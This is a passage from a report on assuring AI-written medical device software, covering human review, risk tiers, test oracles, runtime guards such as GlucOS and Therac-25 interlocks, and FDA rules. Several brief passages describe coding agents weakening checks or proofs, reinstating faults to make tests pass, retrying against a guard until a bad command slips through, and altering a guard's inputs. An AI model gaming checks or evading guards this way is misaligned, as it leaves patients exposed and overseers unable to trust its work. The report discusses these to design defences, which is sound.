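Public projects show a similar pattern. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared AI-generated and human-written changes in the same GitHub projects. Most of the AI-generated changes got no review, and other AI agents did most of the reviews that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people in open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per thousand lines as automation grew. Changes with traces of AI were a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a human review. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very productive people probably caused it.

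People also understand code less well when they did not write it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer-science students to build a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group worked faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot's help, most of the agent group's advantage disappeared.

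How students reviewed the agent's edits also seemed to matter. The six who let edits through automatically got 62% of the questions right on average, while the seven who approved edits file by file got 78%. The groups are tiny, and the file-by-file group knew more about web programming to begin with. Even that group understood their code less well than the average chatbot user.

Experienced developers are more careful, at least in their own field. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 of them work with agents. The nine who were working on familiar kinds of software all reviewed every change. Three others, working outside their field, watched what the agent did and what the program produced but did not necessarily read the code. A web developer building a medical image viewer is also working outside their field, and might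 check that the picture looks right without reading the code that determines which kidney is shown as the left one.

### Deciding who reads what

A person can still read all of a small program. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer could read a 2,000-line dose calculator in about seven hours. A 200,000-line image viewer would take about 17 working weeks, and few people could concentrate for that long. The manufacturer could instead have people read only the parts that could hurt someone, or have another model review the code. The model would take minutes, but it may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the code.

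*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes rules for matching human oversight to risk in regulated industries. For each task, the company asks whether the code affects a function that regulators want people to oversee, how directly it affects customers, whether the company could undo the change without harming anyone, and whether the task involves personal data. Kang applies the rules to a fictional bank and leaves health care for later work, so the device examples in this table are only illustrations.

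| Tier | Which tasks | What a person does | Possible device example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those affecting a function that needs human oversight | Approves the approach before the agent writes code, then authorizes release | Changing a pump's dose calculation |
| 2 | Those affecting customers directly, or indirectly if they involve personal data or cannot be undone safely | Approves release after the agent has written and tested the code | Changing the history screen in a pump's app |
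| 3 | The rest | Steps in if monitoring shows a problem | Changing a tool that formats engineers' logs |

In every tier the company keeps a record of the classification and the test results, and an agent can never approve the release of its own code. If the company isn't sure how to classify a task, the task is supposed to go to tier 1.

However, the printed rules do not always have that effect. They run in a fixed order and stop at the first match, and the rule for customer-facing code comes before the rules for uncertain cases and for connections to high-risk functions. A change to an internal tool that connects directly to a dosing function would therefore go to tier 1, while the same change to a patient's app would go to tier 2. This contradicts Kang's claim that a riskier task never gets less oversight. For example, a change to a screen in Tandem's t:connect app would probably stop at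 tier 2 because patients use the app, and nobody would check the app's link to the pump, where the harm occurred. A manufacturer could fix this by applying the other two rules first.

Kang estimates that the framework preserves between 84% and 97% of the speed of coding agents. This figure comes from assumptions about the work and not from measurements. The central estimate assumes that 70% of tasks are in tier 3 and keep 98% of their speed, 20% are in tier 2 and keep 85%, and 10% are in tier 1 and keep 55%:

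0.70 × 98% + 0.20 × 85% + 0.10 × 55% = 91%

A company that makes infusion pumps would have more high-risk work. If half its tasks were in tier 1, 30% in tier 2 and 20% in tier 3, the same formula would give 73%. That would still be much faster than having a person approve the approach to every task.

### Reviewers that share the writer's blind spots

A second model is useful as a reviewer only if it notices mistakes that the first one missed. As an invented example, suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, of which 70 are slips, such as a wrong variable name, and 30 are wrong assumptions, such as assuming that a CT scanner uses the usual intercept. An independent reviewer that catches 80% of each kind leaves 20 mistakes. A reviewer that shares most of the writer's assumptions might catch 80% of the slips but only 10% of the wrong assumptions, which leaves 14 slips and 27 wrong assumptions. A second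 reviewer of the same kind would remove most of the remaining slips but hardly any of the wrong assumptions. Adding reviewers from one model family may therefore do little about the mistakes that matter most.

Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, warn about this in safety-critical car software. They also cite experiments by Mitropoulos and colleagues in which automated reviewers judged a change differently depending on its description. It therefore seems wise to give the reviewing model the code and the specification, but not the writer's account of why the code is correct.

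Having a different company's model review the code should help, though models with similar training may still make the same wrong assumption. A reviewer whose specification includes "read the intercept from the header" can check the code against it without knowing that scanners differ. For code that could kill someone, it would be reasonable to also require review by a person who knows the device.

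### A checking tool that engineers run themselves

Zinovyeva and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and AUMOVIO, a car-parts supplier, built a coding assistant for AUMOVIO's engineers. Its three tools generate code, edit it, and verify it against a set of rules. Agents often decide for themselves when to run a check, but here engineers can also run the verify tool on any code at any time, because the researchers think a model is badly placed to judge whether its own code needs scrutiny.

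To compare models with people, the researchers set aside 822 functions from AUMOVIO's production code, 574 in C and 248 in C++. Each model wrote its own version of each function from the function's requirements and the rules. Automatic checkers counted violations of coding rules, such as using a memory address without checking it, and of architecture rules, which cover how parts of the software may connect. The table shows the average number of violations per function.

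| Author of the code | C, coding | C, architecture | C++, coding | C++, architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 32B, trained on AUMOVIO's code | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| Same, with near-duplicates removed from training | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

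In C, every model had fewer violations than the engineers, but the researchers do not conclude that the models wrote better code. The checkers look for patterns in the text of one function at a time. An engineer may leave out a check on a memory address because the function that supplies the address already validates it. The checkers can't detect this, so they count a violation. The models added such checks everywhere and scored well. Extra checks also take up memory and make it harder to predict how long the code will run, which would matter in a surgical robot's control loop.

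The C++ rules depend more on AUMOVIO's own conventions, which its engineers follow routinely, and there the engineers did best on the coding rules.

The researchers did not test whether any of the functions worked. A pump function that checked every address and reported every error would get a perfect score even if it multiplied the rate by ten. Pattern checks can still quickly catch some known risks, but the score does not measure safety.

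Nine AUMOVIO developers then used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. Verify got 4 of the 10 votes for most-used tool and the others got 3 each, a difference too small to mean much. Developers also ran Verify on code that people had written, which is more telling. Only one of the nine said that the generated code always conformed to the rules, so the good scores had not made them trust it. Six of the eight with a preference chose the faster versions of the assistant, which answered in roughly 15 to 29 seconds, while the specially trained models took 85 to 94. Busy engineers may skip a slow check, so a device manufacturer would do well to also run its checks automatically before every release.

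### Where the right answer comes from

A test gives a program an input and compares the output with the right answer. The source of the right answer is called the test oracle. That answer is easy to find for a calculator but harder for a new function, and the tester may be tempted to take it from the program being tested.

Take the function that finds a patient's most recent laboratory result but compares dates as text. Here are two tests of it:

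```python
results = [{"date": "28/11/2026", "potassium": 4.1},
           {"date": "03/12/2026", "potassium": 6.8}]

# Written from the code: records what the function does now
assert latest_result(results)["potassium"] == 4.1

# Written from the requirement: the December result is newer
assert latest_result(results)["potassium"] == 6.8
```

The faulty function returns the November result, so it passes the first test and fails the second. If someone repairs the function, the first test fails. A developer in a hurry, or an agent told to make every test pass, might then put the fault back.

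Models often write tests like the first one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with 11 models in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024, accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering). When a model saw a task's description and correct code, 73.9% of its tests had the right expected answer, compared with 47.1% when the code was faulty. With the description alone, the figure was about 72%, so hiding the code lowered accuracy slightly when the code was correct and raised it substantially when the code was faulty.

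The researchers also tried 41 tasks from real software projects. Tests written from the corrected code found 13.5% of the bugs, and tests written from the faulty code found 7.1%. These rates are out of date because the models are from 2023 and 2024. The researchers had to leave out most of the real tasks because the models wrote no usable tests for them. Faulty code reduced the accuracy of a model's tests by 17.1 percentage points when the code came from elsewhere but by only 8.5 points when the model had written it, which complicates the worry about shared blind spots.

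The main effect also appears in newer studies. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, made 60,780 faulty versions of code from 145 past changes to three scientific Python libraries. They kept the faults that the projects' own tests missed but that some test could detect, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the faulty code. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of these tests passed only when the fault was present, and just 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. Most of the others gave the same result with or without the fault.

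Ordinary test generators make this worse because they treat the code as correct. They revise or discard any test that fails, which would include the few tests that exposed a fault. When the researchers followed the tests through each project's later changes, 83% to 91% of those that required the faulty behaviour still required it at the end. A manufacturer should therefore keep the failing tests and have a person decide whether the test or the program is wrong.

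Coverage, the usual measure of testing, does not reveal this problem. It is the share of a program's lines that the tests run, and a test can run a faulty line and still pass. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected 73,785 faulty programs written by five models. Many of the faults were easy to find, so the researchers kept only the hardest one for each task and model, 6,066 in all. AI-written tests made about a third of these programs produce a wrong result, but they detected the error in only 1% to 2% of the programs because the expected answers written into them were wrong.

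### Tests that are able to fail

The simplest remedy is to have a person or another model write the tests from the requirements without seeing the code. Ma and Nasir U. (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, had models derive the expected answers from written requirements alone. The answers matched the requirements more closely than they matched the program's actual behaviour, although accuracy varied widely between models and between bugs. Hamidi and colleagues gave a model only the task description and the test inputs. Detection improved by about 6.6% on average, so this method still leaves many faults for people to find.

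A tester can check the tests by planting faults in the program on purpose and counting how many the tests catch. Suppose a team plants 50 faults and its tests catch 40, or 80%. If the same tests also found 12 real defects, there were probably about 15, so about 3 remain. This assumes that the real defects are as easy to catch as the planted ones, which may not be true. Standard tools plant small slips, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and Hamidi and colleagues found that these were a poor match for the mistakes models make. A better method is to plant mistakes that models are likely to make with this kind of software. For the viewer that shows the kidney mass, a team could plant these:

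| Planted fault | Test that misses it | Test that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1024 from every pixel | Scan with an intercept of −1024 | Scan with an intercept of −1000, in which water must read 0 HU |
| Swap the row and column spacing | Scan with square pixels | Image with pixels of 0.5 by 0.8 mm |
| Reverse left and right | Round object in the centre | Object with a marker on its left side |
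| Use slice thickness as slice spacing | Slices that touch | Slices that overlap |

All the tests in the last column use an image with a known answer. Hospitals already check their scanners by scanning phantoms, objects of known size and density. A team can scan one with a marker taped to the left side and see whether the viewer shows it on the left. Because the phantom is a real object, the right answer doesn't depend on code, whereas it would if the model that wrote the viewer also generated the test image.

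The same idea works for machines that move. If a pump should deliver 5 ml an hour, the water it delivers in two hours should weigh 10 grams, whatever its display shows. For a robot, a separate camera can measure where the tip of the instrument went. In a simulator, testers can set the patient's true glucose and see whether the software gives a safe dose, though this tests only what the simulator models.

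Some tests work without a known correct answer. A tester can measure a line in the viewer, rotate the view and measure the line again. The length should not change. This test would have exposed the fault in InteleShare. Likewise, a dosing program should recommend the same amount of insulin after someone converts every setting and reading from mg/dL to mmol/L.

### How many clean runs are enough

Passing tests can also show how often a program might still fail. If the program fails in a share *p* of its runs, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. When that chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so the tester can rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence. The limit is where:

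(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the tester needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim. Even then, a viewer that hospitals use for 100,000 scans a day could fail up to 10 times a day.

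The rule holds only if the runs represent real use. A tester who ran 30,000 scans in one ordinary week would never have seen the clock-change fault in IntelePACS. A tester who picked dates at random would have needed about 540 runs for a 95% chance of including an affected day, while one who thought of clock changes could have found the fault with one run. Random runs can't replace tests aimed at particular hazards.

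The tester must also recognize every failure. If the check on the results catches only one wrong result in 50, then 30,000 runs with no detected failures show only that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 200.

Strictly, the count of test runs starts again whenever the program changes. For an image viewer that takes two seconds a scan, a computer could do 30,000 runs in about 17 hours. For hour-long infusions, 100 pumps would have to run day and night for almost two weeks. If an agent produced a new version each day, the company could not gather this evidence for every one.

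Kang's framework also relies on clean records, letting a type of task move to a lighter tier after at least 20 releases in a row without a problem if it meets other conditions, including approval from compliance staff. By the exact formula, 20 clean releases show only that the rate of bad releases is below about 14%. A company that makes pumps should ask for many more.

### A practice's platform built by agents

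Ferris and Bonilla studied the operator of a healthcare practice who could not review the code at all. She had no formal training in software and used Claude to build and run a platform that handled scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. They interviewed her twice in 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records. The platform is not a medical device, but the practice used it for real work.

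She oversaw the project at a few points instead of reading the code. She approved the agent's approach before it started, had a separate agent review the result without seeing the earlier conversation, and tried out each change on a private copy before releasing it. The agents had no access to the practice's live data. For hard decisions, she also asked models from Google and OpenAI, but the routine reviewers were Claude models like the builder, so they may have missed the same problems it did.

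This worked well for anything she could see, such as a booking page. She could not see whether a backup was usable or a security audit had finished, so she depended on other programs to tell her, and several of those failed:

- Some backup monitors checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. Restoring a backup and opening a file would have been a better test.
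- An audit stopped running and raised no alarm. A monitor that expects a message every day and raises an alarm when none arrives would have caught this.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks never ran and 78 of the other 80 passed, such a report would show 97.5%, although only 78% of the checks had passed.
- A monitor mistook a long but normal job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's work.

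Medical devices can have the same problems, as Intuitive's check for bent screws did. The automatic repair would be the most dangerous of the four in a device. A monitor that restarted a pump whenever an infusion ran longer than usual could cut off a patient's medicine, so any monitor that can restart a pump needs to be tested as strictly as the pump's own software.

The operator told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." She had the agents recreate past failures and confirmed that the tests caught them.

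Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with four outside sources that she had not used when building them, including the US health-privacy security rule and well-known lists of common software weaknesses. Her checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%. That is a good result for someone without training, although the sources are public and the models may have learned from them. An item counted as covered if a check for it existed, but a check can exist without running, as happened with the audit that silently stopped.

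## Building the system so that one wrong part cannot do much harm

Review, testing and proof all leave some defects behind, so a manufacturer also has to limit the harm a remaining defect can do. The usual way is to give one small part of the system sole control of whatever can hurt the patient, such as a pump's motor, and to check that part as thoroughly as possible. All the other code, whether a person or an AI wrote it, can only send requests to that part, which carries them out, reduces them or refuses them.

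Control engineers call one version of this design the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three components: a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches to the safe one when danger is near. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. It also suits AI-written code, because a company could replace the untrusted controller every week and keep its safety evidence for the other two components.

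The main evidence below comes from 1980s radiation accidents involving software that a person wrote, and from a research system for giving insulin. Neither is a test of AI-written code.

### A radiation machine without its interlocks

The Therac-25, made by the Canadian state company AECL, treated cancer with radiation. For tumours near the skin, it used a weak electron beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it fired a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, and its third position held a mirror for lining up the patient. The strong beam was safe only with the target in place.

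In the earlier Therac-20, protective circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against a wrong setup whatever the computer commanded. In the Therac-25, AECL gave much of this job to software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the eleven machines in use massively overdosed six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. The investigation could link three of these accidents to specific software faults, and all three patients died of complications from the overdose.

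Two of them were at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, where the same fault struck twice in three weeks:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and moved to the bottom of the form. The program marked the entry as complete.
2. The program loaded the X-ray settings and began adjusting the machine's magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
3. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons, and returned to the bottom of the form within those 8 seconds.
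4. The program was supposed to look for edits while it waited for the magnets. Because it cleared a flag too early, it looked only during the first of several short delays and missed the change.
5. A separate routine did pick up the change and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. The screen showed "beam ready", and the operator fired the X-ray beam with no target in its path.

The first Tyler patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, instead of the intended 180. The radiation overwhelmed the dose sensors, so the display showed that he had received too little, and the operator pressed a key to continue. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist, who had practised with the operator, told them how fast they had to type. As a stopgap, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the "up" key and tape over its switch.

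The fault at Yakima, Washington, was in a safety check. While staff set up a treatment, the program ran the same routine several hundred times and added 1 to a number on each pass. Any value except 0 meant that the program had to check the turntable. Here is the logic in Python, though the original was in assembly language:

```python
check_needed = (check_needed + 1) % 256    # one byte holds only 0 to 255
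if check_needed != 0:
    check_turntable()
```

On every 256th pass, the number returned to 0 and the program skipped the check. In January 1987 an operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, with the mirror still in the beam's path. After two attempts the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. A tester who pressed the button 100 times with the turntable in the wrong place would have had only about a one in three chance of seeing the failure. AECL corrected the defect by setting the number to a fixed value.

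The best evidence for interlocks comes from the Therac-20, which also had the Tyler fault. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew as often as three times a week when new students practised on the machine, then stopped blowing for months. A physicist found that the students' unusual ways of editing triggered the same bug. The protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, although nobody had designed them for this bug.

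AECL also planned a circuit for the Therac-25 that would stop the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software. It had not installed the planned changes when the Yakima accident happened, and its quality manager said they would have prevented the accident. So protection planned in response to one software fault would also have prevented harm from another that nobody had found.

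AECL's risk estimates had not shown the danger. Leveson and Turner report that its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at about one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. After an early accident, AECL said that a change to the turntable's switches had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, though it had not established the accident's cause. AECL told a Vancouver clinic that the interlock it had added was redundant. Thirty years later, Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaces hardware interlocks and often controls the ones that remain.

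### An insulin system that distrusts its own dosing model

GlucOS is a research system from the University of California, Davis, that runs on an iPhone and controls an insulin pump. Users can choose any program to calculate their doses, including a neural network that nobody can fully explain. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues designed the system to keep the user safe even if that program is malicious (*GlucOS*).

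| Part | How far GlucOS trusts it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing model | Not at all | A dose limit restricts its requests |
| Pump driver, 14,500 lines | Not at all | A checker compares its messages to the pump with the approved command |
| BioKernel, 5,100 lines | Fully | Small size, with proofs for the critical functions |
| Sensor, pump and phone system | Fully, apart from small measurement errors | Assumption |

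The BioKernel contains the dose limit and a simple model that responds only to measured glucose and earlier doses. Every five minutes, the simple model and the dosing model each propose a pump rate for the next 30 minutes. The BioKernel adds up how much more insulin the dosing model has given over the past three hours than the simple model would have. This extra insulin can't exceed about three hours' worth of background insulin, the insulin a person needs even without eating.

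Suppose someone needs 1 unit an hour, so the largest allowed lead is 3 units, and the dosing model is already 2.6 units ahead. For the next half hour, the simple model proposes 0.5 units and the dosing model proposes 1.5 units. That would add 1 unit to the lead, but only 0.4 units of the allowed lead are left, so the pump delivers 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 units.

The reasoning is that all correct dosing methods give about the same total insulin over a long enough period, because food largely determines how much a person needs. A good model gives some of that insulin earlier. If the model predicts a meal that never comes, the body's own glucose production uses up the extra insulin over the next few hours.

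The researchers tested the limit on 21 simulated patients. They measured the time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the healthy range:

| Dosing method | Average time in range |
|---|---|
| Simple model alone | 82.5% |
| Neural network, no limit | 88.4% |
| Neural network, with limit | 86.8% |
| Ten times the network's dose, no limit | 0% |
| Ten times the network's dose, with limit | 78.2% |

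The limit did little harm when the dosing model was good. Without it, the tenfold overdose kept glucose too low for the whole simulation, which would have killed a real patient. Glucose was still out of range a fifth of the time with the limit in place, and the average doesn't show how much of that time it was dangerously low.

Evidence from real use is limited. One person, "Bob", has used the full system for his own insulin since November 2023. UC Davis Health's *With AI, a new 'metabolic watchdog' takes diabetes care* (2025) identifies him as Sam King, one of the system's designers. In one week with the neural network, his glucose was in range 97.2% of the time, up from 96.3% with the simple model, and never fell below 70 mg/dL. The BioKernel overrode the network for 27% of that week. Six students used only the app's low-glucose warnings, not its insulin dosing, and their time below range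 fell from 2.7% to 1.6% in two months.

### What GlucOS proves, and what it assumes

Venugopalan and colleagues used Dafny to prove 31 properties of eight critical functions, including the 25-line dose limit. Dafny can't check Swift, the app's language, so the researchers translated the code by hand, line by line. The proofs therefore cover only the translation, and a translation mistake could leave a defect in the app undetected.

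They found nine bugs, none of them in the core algorithms. Seven let the app issue commands with invalid values, such as a negative dose or a delivery that lasted 0 seconds. Most were in supporting code such as the user settings. Insulet's app also lost the decimal point in an ordinary part of the software, the field where users type a dose.

The paper contrasts this with the open-source OpenAPS algorithm, whose main dosing function has 1,192 lines, 63 inputs and settings, and 90 branches. If each branch were an independent yes-or-no choice, there would be more than 10²⁷ routes through the function, far too many to test. The comparison with 25 lines is somewhat unfair, because the dose limit also depends on the simple model and the insulin records elsewhere in the BioKernel. It also doesn't show that OpenAPS is unsafe, since studies of similar systems have had good results. By July 2025 King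 had replaced the neural network with rules similar to those of OpenAPS. Nobody has to prove these rules correct inside GlucOS, because they can only make requests.

The simple model can still be wrong if its settings no longer match the patient, for example during exercise, when insulin works more strongly. GlucOS therefore compares the change in glucose that it expects over 30 minutes with the change that the sensor measures:

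expected change − measured change ≤ 30 mg/dL

If the BioKernel predicts a fall of 10 and the sensor shows a fall of 45, the difference is −10 − (−45) = 35, so GlucOS stops the insulin. GlucOS restarts the insulin if the difference returns to normal within two hours, and otherwise hands control to the user. Over 90 days of King's data, the difference was above the threshold 9% of the time, for at most 65 minutes in a row. In the one week the researchers checked by hand, exercise was the cause every time.

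A sensor can be 10% off in either direction, so a steady reading of 150 could hide a true fall from 167 to 136, which is enough to reach the threshold. The check is designed to favour stopping insulin because a short gap is much less dangerous than an overdose.

The trusted part also tends to grow. At first, a separate app sent low-glucose warnings over the internet. One student went canoeing out of phone range and got no warnings, so the researchers moved the warnings into the BioKernel, even though this made the trusted part larger.

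### Kinds of guard

GlucOS combines several guards that are also common in other devices. Each one misses something:

| Guard | How it works | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | Rejects implausible readings and settings | An error code of 2,047 read as a glucose value | A child's sensitivity factor of 12 instead of 216, which is believable for an adult |
| Output limit | Refuses any single action above a maximum | A dose of 50 units when the limit is 10 | A dose of 5 units that should have been 0.5 |
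| Rate limit | Limits the total over time, or sets a minimum gap between actions | The same dose sent twice in a minute | A rate slightly too high all night |
| Watchdog timer | Steps in when the program stops sending a regular signal | A frozen control program | A program that signals on time but calculates wrongly |
| Independent recalculation | Works out the answer separately and compares | A dose ten times too large but under the limit | An error in an input that both calculations use |
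| Safe state | Puts the device in a harmless condition after another guard finds a problem | Further harm from the same fault | Harm that comes from stopping |

An output limit alone is not enough. Suppose a child's glucose is 175 mg/dL, the target is 100, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 150. The correct dose is 75 ÷ 150 = 0.5 units. If a program stores the 150 as 15, it calculates 75 ÷ 15 = 5 units. A limit of 10 units would allow this dose, which could kill the child. A limit of 2 units would block it, but might also block the 3 units that the child needs for a large meal.

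A second program could take the factor from the clinic's prescription and calculate 0.5 units. The first program calculated 5 units, so the pump would hold the dose and ask someone to check. If the second program reads the same stored setting as the first, it will also calculate 5 units and the error will go undetected. Both programs may also rely on the same faulty glucose sensor, so a large dose might justify a finger-prick test, which measures glucose separately.

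The GlucOS dose limit would have the same weakness if its simple model used the factor of 15. The comparison with measured glucose should then stop the insulin, but only after the child's glucose had started to fall, and the pump cannot take back insulin it has already delivered.

Recalculation also works for an image viewer, which has no motor to block. A small separate program could calculate each length from the positions in the DICOM header and hide the measurement if the viewer's figure differed. This check would probably have caught the wrong lengths in InteleShare's rotated views.

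### Retries and ways around the guard

A fixed limit gives the same answer however often a program asks. Other guards judge each request with a statistical test or a trained model, and these sometimes pass a bad one. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show what happens if the untrusted program can keep trying. If the guard wrongly passes 5% of bad requests and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

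- after 10 tries: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%
- after 50 tries: 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

Even an agent that isn't malicious will normally try something else when the guard refuses a command. Wan and colleagues conclude that the guard should work out the full set of safe actions from its own information, whatever the program proposes. Every command must also pass through the guard, and each refusal must lead to a fallback that engineers have already shown to be safe.

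People also retry, so a shutdown that anyone can override with one key offers little protection. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, a Therac-25 shut down and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to continue, as was normal practice, and did so four times in all. AECL later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

Untrusted code can also get around a guard by changing the information the guard relies on. PowerPack, for example, changes some of the inputs to Loop's dosing algorithm. In a design like GlucOS, untrusted code should not be able to change the settings that determine the dose limit.

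### When stopping is not safe

Shutting down was the right response for the Therac-25 because a patient can wait a day for radiation, but insulin delivery can stop only for a while. GlucOS therefore falls back in stages, from the dosing model to the simple model and then to manual control, in which the pump gives only the minimum background insulin.

Some patients with severe heart failure depend on an implanted pump and could die within minutes if it stopped. The pump's guard needs something to switch to, such as a simple controller with its own processor and power supply that holds the speed the doctor set. False alarms also matter more here, because a heart pump can't be off 9% of the time, as King's automatic insulin could.

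More caution can't solve every case. Low blood flow may mean that the heart pump is too slow, or that it is running so fast that it has sucked the heart wall against its inlet. Speeding up the pump helps in the first case and does harm in the second. Wan and colleagues prove that if a guard can't distinguish two situations that need different responses, it can't be both reliable and useful. The designer has to add a measurement that tells them apart.

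If a robot fails in the middle of a cut, a reasonable fallback is to turn off the cutting tool and let the surgeon move the arm by hand, because holding the arm still could tear tissue that moves as the patient breathes. If a da Vinci 5's displays fail, the fallback is for a colleague at the bedside to move the instruments to safety, so the hospital has to make sure that someone in the room has practised doing this.

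### A guard that the same model wrote

A company might ask one coding agent to write both a pump's dosing program and its guard. If the agent wrongly assumes mg/dL in both, the guard will approve every dose the mistake produces. Nuclear engineers have long faced a similar problem with identical copies of software. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations, their established defence is design diversity, which means building the backup differently.

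Leveson argues that almost all software accidents come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors, so even a guard built differently can share the dosing program's mistake if it follows the same requirements. Someone who knows the device should write the guard's specification from the list of hazards, not from the dosing program's requirements.

The guard should also measure something different if possible, as AECL's circuit did by measuring the radiation itself. It need not be software. Nanowerk's *Dual closed-loop insulin system adds chemical safeguard to protect against dangerous overdoses* (2026) describes an automatic pump filled with insulin that itself responds to glucose. The combination cut low glucose from 4.01% to 0.52%, though only in diabetic rats.

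Keeping the guard small helps most. At 300 lines an hour, a person can read a 25-line dose limit in five minutes, while the OpenAPS function would take about four hours. The coding agent that works on the rest of the product should not have permission to change the guard, because an agent trying to finish a task may weaken a check, as Philipp's agents did with their proofs. The team should also test the guard by sending it commands that it must refuse, which is the kind of trial that Intuitive's test for bent screws needed.

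## Clearing the device, releasing it and watching it in use

A company usually needs the FDA's permission to sell an infusion pump or an image viewer in the United States. Once the product is in use, the company has to watch for defects that the checks missed and correct them in every copy. The evidence below is mostly law, guidance and recall records, and nothing links any of the recalls to AI-written code.

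### What the FDA sees

The FDA clears most moderate-risk devices after the company shows that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The riskiest devices, such as heart pumps, need full approval, which usually requires clinical evidence. In both cases, the FDA judges the software mainly from documents. These include the risk management file, the requirements, the design and a list of known defects that the company has not fixed, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions*.

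The FDA's guidance *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* recommends that a company supply "Enhanced" documentation if a software failure could plausibly kill or seriously injure someone, and "Basic" documentation otherwise.

| | Basic | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Risk file, requirements, architecture diagram, version history, known defects | Submitted | Submitted |
| Detailed software design | Stays in the company's files | Submitted |
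| Tests of the finished software | Full results | Full results |
| Tests of single units and of units together | Summary | Full results |
| Source code | Not requested | Not requested |

The company has to judge the danger without counting any protective measures. The morphine pump whose firmware dropped from class C to class A under IEC 62304 because of a separate valve would therefore still need the Enhanced set.

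Suppose a company submits a viewer that subtracts 1024 from every pixel of a CT scan, whatever the scan's intercept. The submission would include a requirement that the viewer show density in Hounsfield units and a report of a test that it passed. An FDA reviewer could find the defect only by noticing that every test scan came from a scanner with the usual intercept, and the report might not list the intercepts. Innolitics acknowledges that the evidence has to be true of the code and that ensuring this is most of the work. FDA inspectors can examine a company's design records, but for most cleared devices any inspection happens after the product is on sale.

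### Whether a company must disclose a coding agent

The FDA's guidance on software submissions does not call for companies to report who or what wrote the code, and no other FDA document appears to require them to disclose a coding assistant. The guidance does call for a description of how the company develops and maintains its software. Many companies provide this by declaring that they follow IEC 62304, which requires them to list their development tools for class C software in their own plan. The company's files would then name the coding assistant, but the FDA's might not.

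The FDA can also require a list of a device's software components, under powers it gained in 2023. The list would include an outside image-decoding library but not a function that a model wrote for the product, because that function is not an outside component.

Another FDA document looks more relevant because it mentions AI tools. The agency issued guidance on "computer software assurance" in September 2025 and replaced it on 3 February 2026, the day after new quality rules for device makers took effect. The current version, the FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), covers software that a company uses to make devices or run its quality system. It excludes software that is itself a medical device or part of one. Whether it applies to a coding agent depends on the job:

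| What the agent does | Does the guidance apply? |
|---|---|
| Writes a pump's dose calculation | No, because that code is part of the device |
| Writes the program that inspects finished pumps | Yes, to the program; the risk is high if no person checks its decisions |
| Runs tests on the factory's software | Yes, but the company can usually do less checking |
| Writes entries in the company's quality records | Yes |
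| Helps a programmer find errors in the complaints system's code | Probably not |

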